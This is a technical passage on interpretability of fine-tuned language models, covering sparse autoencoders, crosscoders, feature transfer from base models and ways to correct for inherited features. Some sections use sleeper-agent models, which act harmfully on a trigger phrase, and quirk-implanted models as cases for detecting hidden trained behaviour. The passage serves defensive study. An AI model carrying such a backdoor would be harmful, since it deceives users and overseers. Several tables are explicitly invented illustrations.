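Few researchers can train 96 SAEs, and a handful gives only a rough estimate of stability. A feature with a 75% chance of recurring will appear in all of four additional SAEs about 32% of the time, so it can easily be mistaken for a fully stable one. *Neighbor Crowding* supplements this estimate with a method that takes less compute, predicting stability from six statistics of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks them correctly about 87% of the time. The best single predictor is how close a feature's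 direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and features in crowded regions are more stable.

The choice of SAE also matters. For Pythia-70m, *Neighbor Crowding* reports that 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 active features per token, but only 3% when it kept 256. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training and smaller dictionaries increased agreement, and that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. To find out whether A inherited its legal feature, a researcher could train five moderately sized SAEs on A and run the whole test with each. If a legal feature appears in all five and scores far above the controls in each, the result doesn't depend on one SAE's random start.

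## How much of a fine-tuned model's dictionary was already in its base?

We could answer this question one feature at a time with the inheritance score, but most researchers have taken an easier approach. They train a dictionary on the base model, apply it to the fine-tuned model's activations, and check how well it reconstructs them. This measures how much of the fine-tuned model's activity the base model's features can account for, but not what proportion of the fine-tuned model's features came from the base, because a base dictionary has no entries for new features.

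### Early transfer experiments

Researchers first tested this kind of transfer in 2024, on three pairs of base and chat models. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, using the same general text and a middle layer of each model, and applied each SAE to both models. Transfer worked in both directions for the Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B pairs. When reconstructions from Mistral's base SAE replaced the chat model's activations, the chat model predicted text almost as well as with its own SAE, though the base SAE used more active features per token. These results exclude the few tokens with extremely large activations, which neither SAE could reconstruct in the other model.

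Transfer failed for the third pair, the first version of Gemma 2B. The weights of its base and chat models differ far more than is usual for a fine-tune, and the researchers took this to be the explanation. Later experiments that year applied base dictionaries to models fine-tuned for particular tasks, and again Gemma did badly:

| | Gemma 2B and a Python fine-tune | Mistral-7B and a mathematics fine-tune |
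|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' activations | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Variance explained in the base model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Variance explained in the fine-tuned model | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Added prediction loss in the base model | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Added prediction loss in the fine-tuned model | 4.21 | 0.16 |
| Average correlation of a feature's values in the two models | 0.39 | 0.96 |

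The Python model started from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, so two rounds of fine-tuning separate it from the base. Mistral's dictionary lost only a tenth of a point of explained variance, but Sweeney's Qwen2.5 base dictionary lost more than half of its explained variance on the heavily retrained Math model.

The last row of the table, the most useful one here, is nearly an inheritance score, except that the dictionary came from the base model. It covers a sample of up to 1,000 features per pair. In Mistral, most of the sampled features were active on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. In Gemma, about 10% of them still had a correlation above 0.8, even though the dictionary as a whole reconstructed the activations far worse than guessing the mean. The test used the general text on which the SAEs had trained, so the features might look less stable on Python code or mathematics.

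### When reconstruction and prediction disagree

*Gemma Scope* compares dictionaries trained on the base Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained on its instruction-tuned version, using both to reconstruct activations from 1,024 responses written by the instruction-tuned model. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, the base dictionaries harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than its own dictionaries did, though the gap in reconstruction error was larger. Rescaling the instruction-tuned activations to the base model's average size didn't help, so a difference in scale probably doesn't explain the gap.

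Prediction loss can also make a dictionary look better than it is. When loss was measured on users' prompts rather than the model's responses, inserting a base dictionary sometimes improved the predictions. *Gemma Scope* explains that instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict what users write. A base dictionary that discards some of what instruction tuning added may therefore push the model back towards the base model's behaviour, which is better for predicting users' prompts.

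Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, ran a similar comparison on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, the text-diffusion model. Both versions are diffusion models, so the comparison isolates the effect of instruction tuning from that of changing the training objective. They trained a set of dictionaries on each version and applied both sets to the instruction-tuned version's activations. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets performed almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base dictionary raised the model's loss more than the instruction-tuned one did, and the difference was especially large on responses to instructions.

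We would expect that pattern if changes accumulate with depth. But the close agreement at the other layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues divide the reconstruction error by the activations' total squared length, instead of their squared deviation from the mean, so a dictionary scores better just by reproducing the mean activation. They also find that inserting a dictionary into Dream's early layers can lower the model's loss below its original value, so loss is a doubtful measure of fidelity in those layers.

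### Separating new text from new weights

A base dictionary can do worse on a chat model simply because chat text is unfamiliar. To separate the two effects, *Feature Drift* changes the text first and the model second. It uses base dictionaries with 65,536 features for six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each:

| Dictionary from | Activations from | Text | Change in unexplained variance |
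|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | General web text | Starting point |
| Base | Base | Chat conversations | About 5% more |
| Base | Chat model | Chat conversations | A further 2–3% |

So more of the loss came from the new text than from the new weights. The base dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models themselves, and the true gap may be larger because the chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss at either step. *Feature Drift* attributes this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would mean the base models had already been trained on chat-like text.

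The three rows leave out a fourth combination, the chat model on general text, so we can't tell whether the 2–3% comes from the new weights alone or from those weights acting on chat text in particular.

Stage-wise dictionary fine-tuning covers all four combinations of model and text and follows each feature separately. For example, we might study a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger phrase appears and then do something harmful. We first train a dictionary on the base model's activations for ordinary text, then fine-tune it on the base model's activations for text that contains the trigger, and finally on the sleeper agent's activations for the same text. We fine-tune a second copy of the first dictionary in the opposite order, on the sleeper agent's activations for ordinary text and then for text that contains the trigger. Because each stage starts from the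 previous stage's dictionary, every feature keeps its number, and the cosine between its old and new decoder directions measures how far each stage turned it.

The cosines in this table are invented:

| Feature | Text first: new text | Text first: new weights | Weights first: new weights | Weights first: new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing common in the new text | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
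| Response to the trigger | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The phrasing feature changes direction whenever the new text is introduced, whichever model processes it, so the change doesn't depend on the sleeper agent's weights. The trigger feature changes direction only in the last stage of each order, when the weights that produce the behaviour and the text that triggers it are both present. An experiment that changed only one of them would miss this.

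Continued training moves a dictionary's directions a little even when the model and text stay the same. Training a third copy of the dictionary for equally long on the original model and text would give a baseline for this rotation. A direction that has rotated a long way may now represent something quite different, so we can't tell from a large rotation alone whether fine-tuning altered an old feature or the dictionary reused that feature's entry for a new one.

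### What good transfer means

Researchers disagree about why base dictionaries work so well on fine-tuned models. The simplest explanation, and the one given with the first 2024 experiments, is that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. *Feature Drift* argues instead that the fine-tuned model uses the old features on new inputs. A third possibility is that fine-tuning adds features too rare or too weak to affect an average. All three could be true of the same model, since they may apply to different tokens and features.

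To test the first explanation, *Feature Drift* compares base and chat activations on 10 million tokens of general text. In the median model, the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.9 for about 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. Nearly unchanged activations could therefore explain most of the transfer, at least on general text, but not what happens on the tokens below 0.9.

For the tokens that did change, two ratios describe how the base dictionary copes:

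$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{IR}=\frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The first ratio uses averages over tokens, and $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. This ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The second ratio, where $F$ is the set of features active on a token, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each dictionary keeps 100 features active per token, so the two models share about 18 of them at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

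The low overlap is good evidence that different old features become active. But some of the switching may be trivial, because a small change in an activation can reverse the order of two features nearly tied for hundredth place. *Feature Drift* has no control for this, such as the overlap after adding random noise of the same size. A value of 0.7 for the first ratio means that the squared reconstruction error is 70% as large as the squared difference between the two models, and new features could be part of that error.

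### Similar activations with different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* finds large changes in features even where the raw activations look almost the same. It starts with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, not the pretrained one, and fine-tunes four copies separately. Three of them trained on 2,000 examples each of logical inference, school mathematics or harmful requests, and the fourth on 50 examples of calling software tools. The starting model supplied the dictionary, with 262,144 features. This table shows the average cosine between the starting model and each final model, first for raw activations and then for the lists of feature values:

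| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7: raw | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: raw | Layer 22: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The gap between the two measures isn't necessarily mysterious. Much of a raw activation may be the same for every token, and this constant part raises the cosine without saying anything about the text. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that it accounts for 90% of the squared length, and that the rest is specific to the token and perpendicular to it. If fine-tuning leaves the constant part alone and the token-specific parts of the two models have a cosine of $c$, then

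$$0.9+0.1\,c=0.96$$

gives $c=0.6$, close to the feature cosine in the first row. So a raw cosine of 0.96 is quite compatible with large changes in what the model represents about each token.

The paper doesn't report reconstruction error, so we don't know whether the old features still describe the new activations well. If they do, the low feature cosines are evidence of old features in new roles, but otherwise the dictionary may not capture part of the change. The four models are also siblings in the sense used here, but the paper compares each one only with its starting point, not with the others.

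It also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers, because it counts 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. I don't find this convincing, because the count always includes ten features for each direction of change that stands out statistically, so the comparison is between three such directions and one. The cosines above suggest the opposite, that safety training changed the features at layer 22 much more than those at layer 7, as the other tasks did.

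### Old features and refusal

*Feature Drift* offers causal evidence that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B reuses features from its base model. It studies refusal, which a single direction in the model's activations can largely control. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

The experiment tests whether features from the *base* model's dictionary can rebuild the refusal direction. It takes the 64 features whose values in the chat model rise most on harmful requests, and finds the combination of their decoder directions that best fits the refusal direction. It then repeats this with the 64 features whose values rise most in the base model. The two sets share only 5 features.

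Removing the direction built from the chat model's choices lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the direction built from the base model's choices left about 70% of responses to harmful requests safe, and with that direction added, the model refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests. Old features that are not the base model's main response to harmful text therefore contribute to the chat model's refusals.

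These old features may not be the whole mechanism. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true one, so it accounts for about $0.51^2\approx 26\%$ of the true direction's squared length. That is well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would reach a cosine of about 0.17. But the remaining 74% could consist of other old features, new ones, or both. The two models also received the requests in different formats. The chat model's values come from the last token of its chat template, while the base model's come from an ordinary line break, so part of the difference between the two sets of values may come from the template rather than the weights.

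### How a good average can hide new features

A dictionary can explain 95% of the variance in a fine-tuned model's activations and still miss every feature that fine-tuning added. Suppose that, before we count any new features, the fine-tuned model's activations have a variance of 100 and the base dictionary explains 96 of it. Fine-tuning has also added 50 new features. Each is active on one token in a thousand, adds a squared length of 20 when it is active, and points in a direction that the base dictionary can't represent. Together they add

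$$50\times 0.001\times 20=1$$

to the variance and, since the dictionary misses all of it, 1 to the error. The unexplained fraction is now

$$\frac{4+1}{100+1}\approx 0.05$$

The dictionary still explains 95%, only one percentage point less than if there had been no new features. But on a token where a new feature is active, that feature contributes about a sixth of the squared length, and it might determine whether the model refuses.

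Such features are just as easy to overlook in the average prediction loss. If only one new feature is active at a time, the 50 features affect 5% of tokens. If missing a feature raises the loss on that token by 0.2, the average loss rises by only 0.01. *Gemma Scope* suggests a similar explanation for why its base dictionaries did worse on reconstruction than on prediction.

The same arithmetic shows that we can infer little about the number of new features from the transfer results. Each new feature in the example adds 0.02 percentage points to the unexplained variance, so an increase of 2 percentage points could come from a hundred new features, or from a thousand if each were ten times rarer. Even a thousand would be under 2% of a dictionary with 65,536 entries. The evidence therefore supports the view that ordinary chat tuning leaves most of a base model's features usable, but it can't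 show whether these include the few features that matter most to the new behaviour.

### Fine-tuning that replaces the features

Results from image models show that fine-tuning doesn't always preserve the old features. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, study CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They trained an SAE on the output of CLIP's pretrained image network and applied it to several versions fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs:

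| Version that supplied the activations | CKA with the pretrained version | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of pretrained and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change in the output | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on newly active features | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

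After ordinary fine-tuning, the pretrained model's dictionary reconstructs the output less accurately than guessing the mean, and only about a fifth of the features active in the pretrained model remain active. A rotation of the output can't explain this, because CKA ignores rotations and still falls to 0.40. However, the measurement comes from the network's final output, which fine-tuning for a new task probably changes the most.

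The fourth row most clearly shows old features in a new arrangement. Unexplained variance is almost the same as in the pretrained network, and CKA rounds to 1, but a third of the active features are different. If Morelli and colleagues had reported only the reconstruction error, we might have concluded that fine-tuning had changed nothing.

The penalty in the last row applies when the network activates a feature that was inactive for the same image before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In one example, the pretrained network misclassifies a pirate ship as a schooner, and fine-tuning corrects this by strengthening the "pirate ship" feature while keeping a weaker "schooner" feature. The penalised version classifies 82.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 68.3% for the pretrained model.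 So this task didn't require new features, even though ordinary fine-tuning changed the representation drastically. Large changes in a fine-tuned model's dictionary are not evidence that the base model's features were inadequate.

### Following features through a merge

Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks recovered some of the lost features, raising the overlap from 0.19 to 0.43. Developers also often average models fine-tuned from the same base to combine what each has learned, and these merges give us another way to trace where a feature came from.

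Changes in features are easiest to track in a one-layer model, because no earlier layers can add changes of their own. Suppose we fine-tune one copy of a one-layer model on children's stories and another on code, then average their weights to get a merged model. We train a dictionary on each of the four models (the base, the two fine-tuned copies and the merged model) and match features by the tokens on which they are active. A feature for quotation marks might appear in all four. A feature for a character's name might appear only in the story model and the merged one. A feature for a rare programming error might be present in the base, missing from the story model, and present again in the merged one.

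If activations change roughly in proportion to the weights, the merged model's activation for a token is

$$x_{\text{merged}}\approx x_0+\tfrac{1}{2}(d_A+d_B)$$

where $x_0$ is the base model's activation and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the changes from fine-tuning. A feature that both siblings inherited unchanged keeps its full strength, because it is part of $x_0$. A feature that only the story model acquired loses half of its input. Say that the encoder receives 1.6 for this feature on one token and 0.9 on another, and that the feature's bias is −0.5. In the story model its values are 1.1 and 0.4. In the merged model the inputs fall to 0.8 and 0.45, so the first value drops to 0.3 and the second to zero.

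We should therefore expect merging to weaken features that only one sibling acquired and to preserve those that both inherited. But if both siblings acquired the same feature after branching, with the same direction and strength, $d_A$ and $d_B$ both contain it, so their average also preserves it in full. If a feature survives a merge at full strength, that suggests the siblings share it, but not that they inherited it.

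## How can inherited matches be removed from a cross-model comparison?

If we know which features the siblings inherited, we can set those aside and count matches only among the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sibling A's dictionary has 1,000 features and 600 of them match a feature in sibling B. It would be natural to report that the two models converge on 60% of their features. But 700 of A's features have high inheritance scores, and they account for most of the matches:

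| Features in A | Total | Matched in B | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 700 | 480 | 220 |
| Not inherited | 300 | 120 | 180 |

Some features match by chance. If 5% of features match in a shuffled comparison, we should expect 15 chance matches among the 300 features that A did not inherit. Subtracting these leaves $120-15=105$ matches, so the rate of convergence after branching is $105/300=35\%$.

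The calculation excludes inherited features from both the numerator and the denominator because the siblings already had them when they branched and so could not have learned them separately. Dividing by all 1,000 features would instead give 10.5%, the share of A's dictionary that comes from convergence after branching. That share depends heavily on how much fine-tuning A received. A lightly tuned model with only 50 new features, 17.5 of which match after the chance correction, has the same 35% rate, but those matches are under 2% of its dictionary.

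Subtracting all 15 lucky matches is slightly too harsh, since only a feature without a real counterpart can match by luck. If a fraction $p$ of the new features have real counterparts, then

$$p+0.05\,(1-p)=0.40$$

and $p$ is about 37%. The gap between the two answers grows with the chance floor.

The inherited row suggests that even 37% may be too low. B started from the same base as A, so it should still have most of the features A inherited, yet only $(480-35)/700\approx 64\%$ of them match after the chance correction. B may have lost some of the others, but the matching probably missed many, since even two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features. If it misses new features equally often, the simple estimate of 35% could rise to about $0.35/0.64\approx 55\%$. We can avoid using B's dictionary by running B's activations through A's encoder, as we did with the base model,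 but that test can miss a new feature if B represents it in a different direction than A does.

We should also check the partners in B. If a feature seems new in A but its partner in B has a high inheritance score, the base model very probably had the feature, and it has only moved in A. Suppose this is true of 30 of the 120 matches. Reclassifying them as inherited leaves 270 new features and 90 matches. After we subtract the 13.5 matches expected by chance, the rate falls to 28%.

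### Features near the threshold

Inheritance scores form a continuum, so the result depends on where we draw the line. The middle row here is the original example, and the other rows are also invented:

| Score that counts as inherited | Not inherited | Matched in B | Expected by luck | Convergence after branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 120 | 15 | 35% |
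| 0.7 | 420 | 204 | 21 | 44% |

Raising the threshold moves partly inherited features into the "new" group. Many of these match B because B inherited parts of the same features, so the estimate of convergence rises even though the models haven't changed. Researchers whose estimates vary with the threshold in this way should report the whole range.

Another option is to leave doubtful features unclassified. Minder and colleagues score each feature from 0 to 1 by comparing the lengths of its directions in the base and chat models. They call a feature base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9, and leave the rest unlabelled. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead derives the boundaries from the data, by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the features' scores. This is less arbitrary, but a mixture model will produce boundaries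 even where the scores have no natural gaps. The gaps can also be misleading. Minder and colleagues found that the three neat clusters produced by a standard crosscoder were an artefact of its training penalty.

### Correcting each match separately

A graded correction needs no inheritance threshold. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between a feature's values in A and its partner's values in B, and let $r_{A0}$ and $r_{B0}$ be each one's correlation with the feature's values in the base model. If the base were the only thing connecting the siblings, we would expect $r_{AB}$ to be about $r_{A0}\,r_{B0}$. The partial correlation measures what is left beyond that:

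$$r_{AB\cdot 0}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{A0}\,r_{B0}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{A0}^2)(1-r_{B0}^2)}}$$

This is the same as fitting a straight line that predicts A's values from the base's, doing likewise for B, and correlating the two sets of prediction errors. Statisticians call this regressing out the base. Take two matches that look equally good:

| Feature | $r_{AB}$ | $r_{A0}$ | $r_{B0}$ | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
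| Legal language | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Refusal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

For legal language, the base predicts a correlation of $0.85\times 0.90=0.765$. Subtracting this from the observed correlation leaves 0.035, and dividing by 0.230 gives 0.15. For refusal, the base predicts a correlation of only 0.05, so nearly all of the match remains.

The formula assumes that the base model supplies a single series of values, but here it supplies two, one through A's encoder and one through B's. These can differ. For example, A's legal feature might cover contracts and court documents, while B's covers only court documents. Removing A's series alone could leave inherited similarity that appears only in B's. We therefore need to predict each sibling's values from both series together and correlate the errors.

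Noisy readings remove too little. Suppose that the base model has some true legal signal, and that A's values, B's values and the two readings of the base are all equal to that signal plus unrelated noise. If the noise is such that any two of these four series correlate at 0.80, the siblings' match comes entirely from the base, and a perfect correction would leave zero. But regressing out one reading leaves

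$$\frac{0.80-0.64}{1-0.64}\approx 0.44$$

and regressing out both still leaves 0.31. With ten equally noisy readings from different dictionaries, the remainder would drop to 0.09, provided that the dictionaries don't all make the same mistakes.

Absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a narrower feature already covers them, is one source of this noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews an example from Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S is inactive on "short", which has its own feature. If a legal feature has gaps like this in the base model but not in the siblings, the correction will leave some inherited similarity in place.

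### Sparse values and straight lines

A partial correlation removes only what a straight line can predict from the base values, and feature values seldom follow a straight line because they are zero on most tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raises the threshold of an inherited feature by 1 in both siblings, so that base values of 0, 1 and 2 on three tokens become 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting line predicts $-1/6$, $1/3$ and $5/6$, which leaves errors of $1/6$, $-1/3$ and $1/6$ in both siblings. Because the errors are identical, the partial correlation is 1, even though the base values completely determine the feature's values in A and B.

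It is safer to compare the siblings on tokens where the base model's value is roughly constant. The most informative tokens are those where neither reading of the base is active. If there are 100,000 such tokens and the feature is active on 100 of them in each sibling, unrelated features would overlap on $100\times 100/100{,}000=0.1$ tokens on average. An overlap of 60 would be good evidence that the siblings share something the base lacked. We should still check the values before the ReLU, in case the base model fell just short of the threshold on those 60 tokens.

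### Removing the base from a whole representation

We can apply the same idea to CKA, which needs no dictionary. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, noticed that two networks can get a high CKA simply because the inputs resemble each other. If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any network, even one with random weights, will give them similar activations.

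Their correction starts with a table of similarities between examples. If $X_A$ holds A's activations, with one row per example, then $K_A=X_AX_A^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. A similar table, $K^0$, describes the raw inputs. The correction subtracts the multiple of $K^0$ that fits best:

$$dK_A=K_A-\hat\alpha_A K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha_A=\frac{\langle K^0,K_A\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

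where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. After doing the same for B, Cui and colleagues compute CKA from the two corrected tables. The subtraction can produce a table that no real set of activations could have, so they first drop its negative eigenvalues and rescale it.

One demonstration compared the first layer of a pretrained image network with that of a fine-tuned version (the related pair). It also compared two networks made nearly random by adding large noise to the pretrained weights (the random pair). Ordinary CKA scored the random pair higher, at 0.99 against 0.95 for the related pair. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

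For our purpose, $K^0$ should describe the base model's activations at the same layer instead of the raw inputs. This is an adaptation that Cui and colleagues did not test. To see what it removes, write A's activations as $X_A=X_0+D_A$, where $D_A$ holds the changes from fine-tuning. Then

$$K_A=X_0X_0^{\top}+X_0D_A^{\top}+D_AX_0^{\top}+D_AD_A^{\top}$$

The first term is the base model's own table, which the correction can remove. The last term describes which examples fine-tuning changed in similar ways, which is what we want to compare between siblings. The two middle terms complicate the comparison because they mix these changes with the base. For example, if both siblings only strengthen the inherited legal feature, legal texts become more similar to each other in both, and the corrected CKA will be high. Both siblings now give legal language more weight, but neither has learned a new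 feature.

Cui and colleagues also found that the input correction made comparisons after fine-tuning more sensible. They fine-tuned a multilingual language model on a sentence-similarity task in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and tested whether it stayed closest to the pretrained model on the languages most like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the model's similarity to its pretrained version was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. The difference is large, though it comes from only four languages.

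### Comparing the changes directly

Since siblings share a coordinate frame, we can also subtract the base model's activation on each token and compare $d_A=x_A-x_0$ with $d_B=x_B-x_0$. In the earlier toy example, A's fine-tuning added $(0.3,\,-0.2)$ to the activation for "plaintiff" and B's added $(-0.2,\,0.3)$. The siblings' activations have a cosine of 0.97, but the cosine of the changes is

$$\frac{0.3\times(-0.2)+(-0.2)\times 0.3}{0.3^2+0.2^2}\approx -0.92$$

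The models look almost identical although fine-tuning pushed them in nearly opposite directions.

Subtracting $x_0$ can also make siblings appear to have learned something in common when both have only lost part of $x_0$. Suppose fine-tuning halves $x_0$ in both siblings and adds to each an unrelated vector half as long as $x_0$. Subtracting all of $x_0$ then leaves $-0.5\,x_0$ in both changes, which gives them a cosine of $0.25/(0.25+0.25)=0.5$. To avoid this, we can estimate how much of $x_0$ each sibling retains, using one multiple for the whole layer, and subtract only that much. Here the multiple is 0.5, and the corrected cosine is zero.

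A constant shift causes a similar problem. If both teams train on chat data, fine-tuning might add nearly the same vector to every token in both models, which would make the average cosine high whatever the text. Subtracting each model's average change before comparing individual tokens separates this shift from changes that depend on the text's content. The similarity is worth reporting both before and after subtraction, because the shift may also be real convergence.

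Comparing raw changes includes those that no dictionary captures, which can be a large part of the total. Minder and colleagues used their Gemma crosscoder to try to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. Replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap between the models' predictions. Replacing only the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. But we can't tell from a high cosine between raw changes which features changed.

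### One dictionary for all three models

A crosscoder can describe the changes as features without matching separate dictionaries. The two-model version described earlier could compare each sibling with the base, but we would then have to match features across two crosscoders. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training one crosscoder on a base model and two siblings. One sibling had learned from worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without supplying the working.

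Each feature in this crosscoder has one activation value per token and three decoder directions. If $d^{(0)}$, $d^{(A)}$ and $d^{(B)}$ are those directions, the model attribution score for A is

$$\mathrm{MAS}_A=\frac{\lVert d^{(A)}\rVert_1}{\lVert d^{(0)}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{(A)}\rVert_1+\lVert d^{(B)}\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. An inherited feature that keeps its strength scores about a third for every model. A feature that both siblings acquired should score near zero for the base and near a half for each sibling. With invented lengths of 0.1, 1.2 and 0.7, for example, the scores are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, which suggests a new feature that is stronger in A.

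However, the training objective favours inherited features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why for two models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, and their argument extends to three. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that has it and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty for each. An inherited feature, which all three models have, then improves the objective by 6, a feature that both siblings acquired by 4, and a feature in only one sibling by 2. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, training tends to leave out new features first.

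The new features that do get a dictionary entry may be hard to interpret. In comparisons of real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. They reproduced the difference in frequency with synthetic data when 1,024 dictionary entries had to represent 700 true features, but not when 4,096 entries had to represent 450. So part of the apparent difference between the models comes from a shortage of dictionary entries.

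As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared features and applied a much lower sparsity penalty to them. Most of the model-specific features then became interpretable. In a comparison involving a sleeper agent, about 90% of them related to the agent's trained behaviour. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they couldn't explain why both models in a pair always had almost the same number of model-specific features.

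A large proportion of shared features isn't evidence of inheritance. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch on the same text. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Their crosscoder classed about 82% of features as shared, although the models had no checkpoint in common. For many shared features, the directions in the two models had a cosine near zero, which Chaudhari and colleagues took as a sign that the standard method overestimates sharing. The method may do so, but separately trained models have different coordinate frames, so we would expect a low cosine even for features that really are the same.

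### Crosscoders designed to find differences

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve some dictionary features for model A and some for model B, and let the two models share the rest. A feature reserved for A has no direction in B, so it can't help reconstruct B, and training doesn't push it to represent something the models share. The method could be extended to siblings by adding a group of features that both siblings can use but the base cannot.

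In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled as exclusive. The extra false positives are acceptable in a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But the design is poorly suited to counting convergence, because the researcher chooses how many entries to reserve, and training may fill them with inherited features if there are too few new ones.

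Jiralerspong and Bricken check for such mistakes with an exclusivity score. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate the feature's direction. They then add the original direction to the first model and the translated one to the second while each generates text, and another language model rates how similar the effects are. If the effects are quite different, the feature is probably exclusive. Siblings already share a coordinate frame, so for them it would be better to add the direction to the base model without translating it.

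Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, study narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact. This may change activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder hardly benefits from representing the change. Their method adds a term to the training objective that depends only on the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\lVert (x_A-x_0)-(W_A-W_0)\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

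Here $W_A$ and $W_0$ hold the decoder directions for the two models, and $z_\Delta$ contains the feature values with the shared features set to zero, so those features cannot explain the difference. Kassem and colleagues also have the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, then run both models on all the answers. This supplies more text on which the models are likely to differ.

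They tested the method on ten models with deliberately trained quirks and found features that could strengthen or suppress the trained behaviour. They also added those features' directions to the base model to see whether it could already produce the behaviour. If the base model responds the same way, fine-tuning may have taught the model when to use an inherited direction rather than creating a new one.

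None of these designs fully solves the problem of inheritance. Minder and colleagues say that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* separates some of these cases by using the angle between a shared feature's directions in the two models to tell whether it has kept its base direction. But an old feature can keep its direction and still start responding to new text, so we would also need its firing share on each kind of text.

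### When the correction removes too much

A strong correction can remove real convergence along with inherited matches. Suppose both siblings learn to refuse dangerous requests, and their new refusal features point partly in the direction of the base model's danger feature. When we run the base model's activations through either sibling's encoder, the refusal feature responds to nearly the same requests as it does in the sibling. The refusal features will have high inheritance scores, and the partial correlation will remove most of their match, even though the base model never refused anything.

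Adding more controls makes this worse. We could predict A's feature from the base model's whole activation, which has hundreds or thousands of entries, instead of from two readings. With that many inputs, the prediction could reproduce a new feature by combining old ones, leaving nothing to compare.

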